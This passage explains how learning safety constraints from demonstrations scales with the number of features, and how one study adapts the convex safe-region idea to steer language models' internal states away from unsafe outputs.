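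The demonstrators' goals must also vary enough to reveal what is allowed, and covering more features takes more variety. In simplified tests with a single state, Lindner and colleagues found that the number of demonstrations needed rose with the number of features but hardly changed with the number of constraints. More features also require more computation. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) states that the running time of the algorithm that builds the hull grows as the number of points raised to the power of half the number of features. For 200 demonstrations, that is a factor of 40,000 with four features and about 10²³ with twenty.

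Chen and colleagues adapted this geometry to language models, whose internal representations have far too many dimensions to use it directly. They kept a safe region with flat faces but learned the faces by training a classifier on texts labelled safe or unsafe. During generation, their method pushes the model's internal state back inside the region whenever it leaves. In tests with nine kinds of attack on three models, this made attacks succeed much less often and left the models' scores on a general knowledge test about the same. The method still needs no reward, but it needs examples of unsafe behaviour, and a wrong label can move a face in either direction. It also lacks CoCoRL's guarantee, because a trained boundary can enclose points that aren't mixtures of safe examples.
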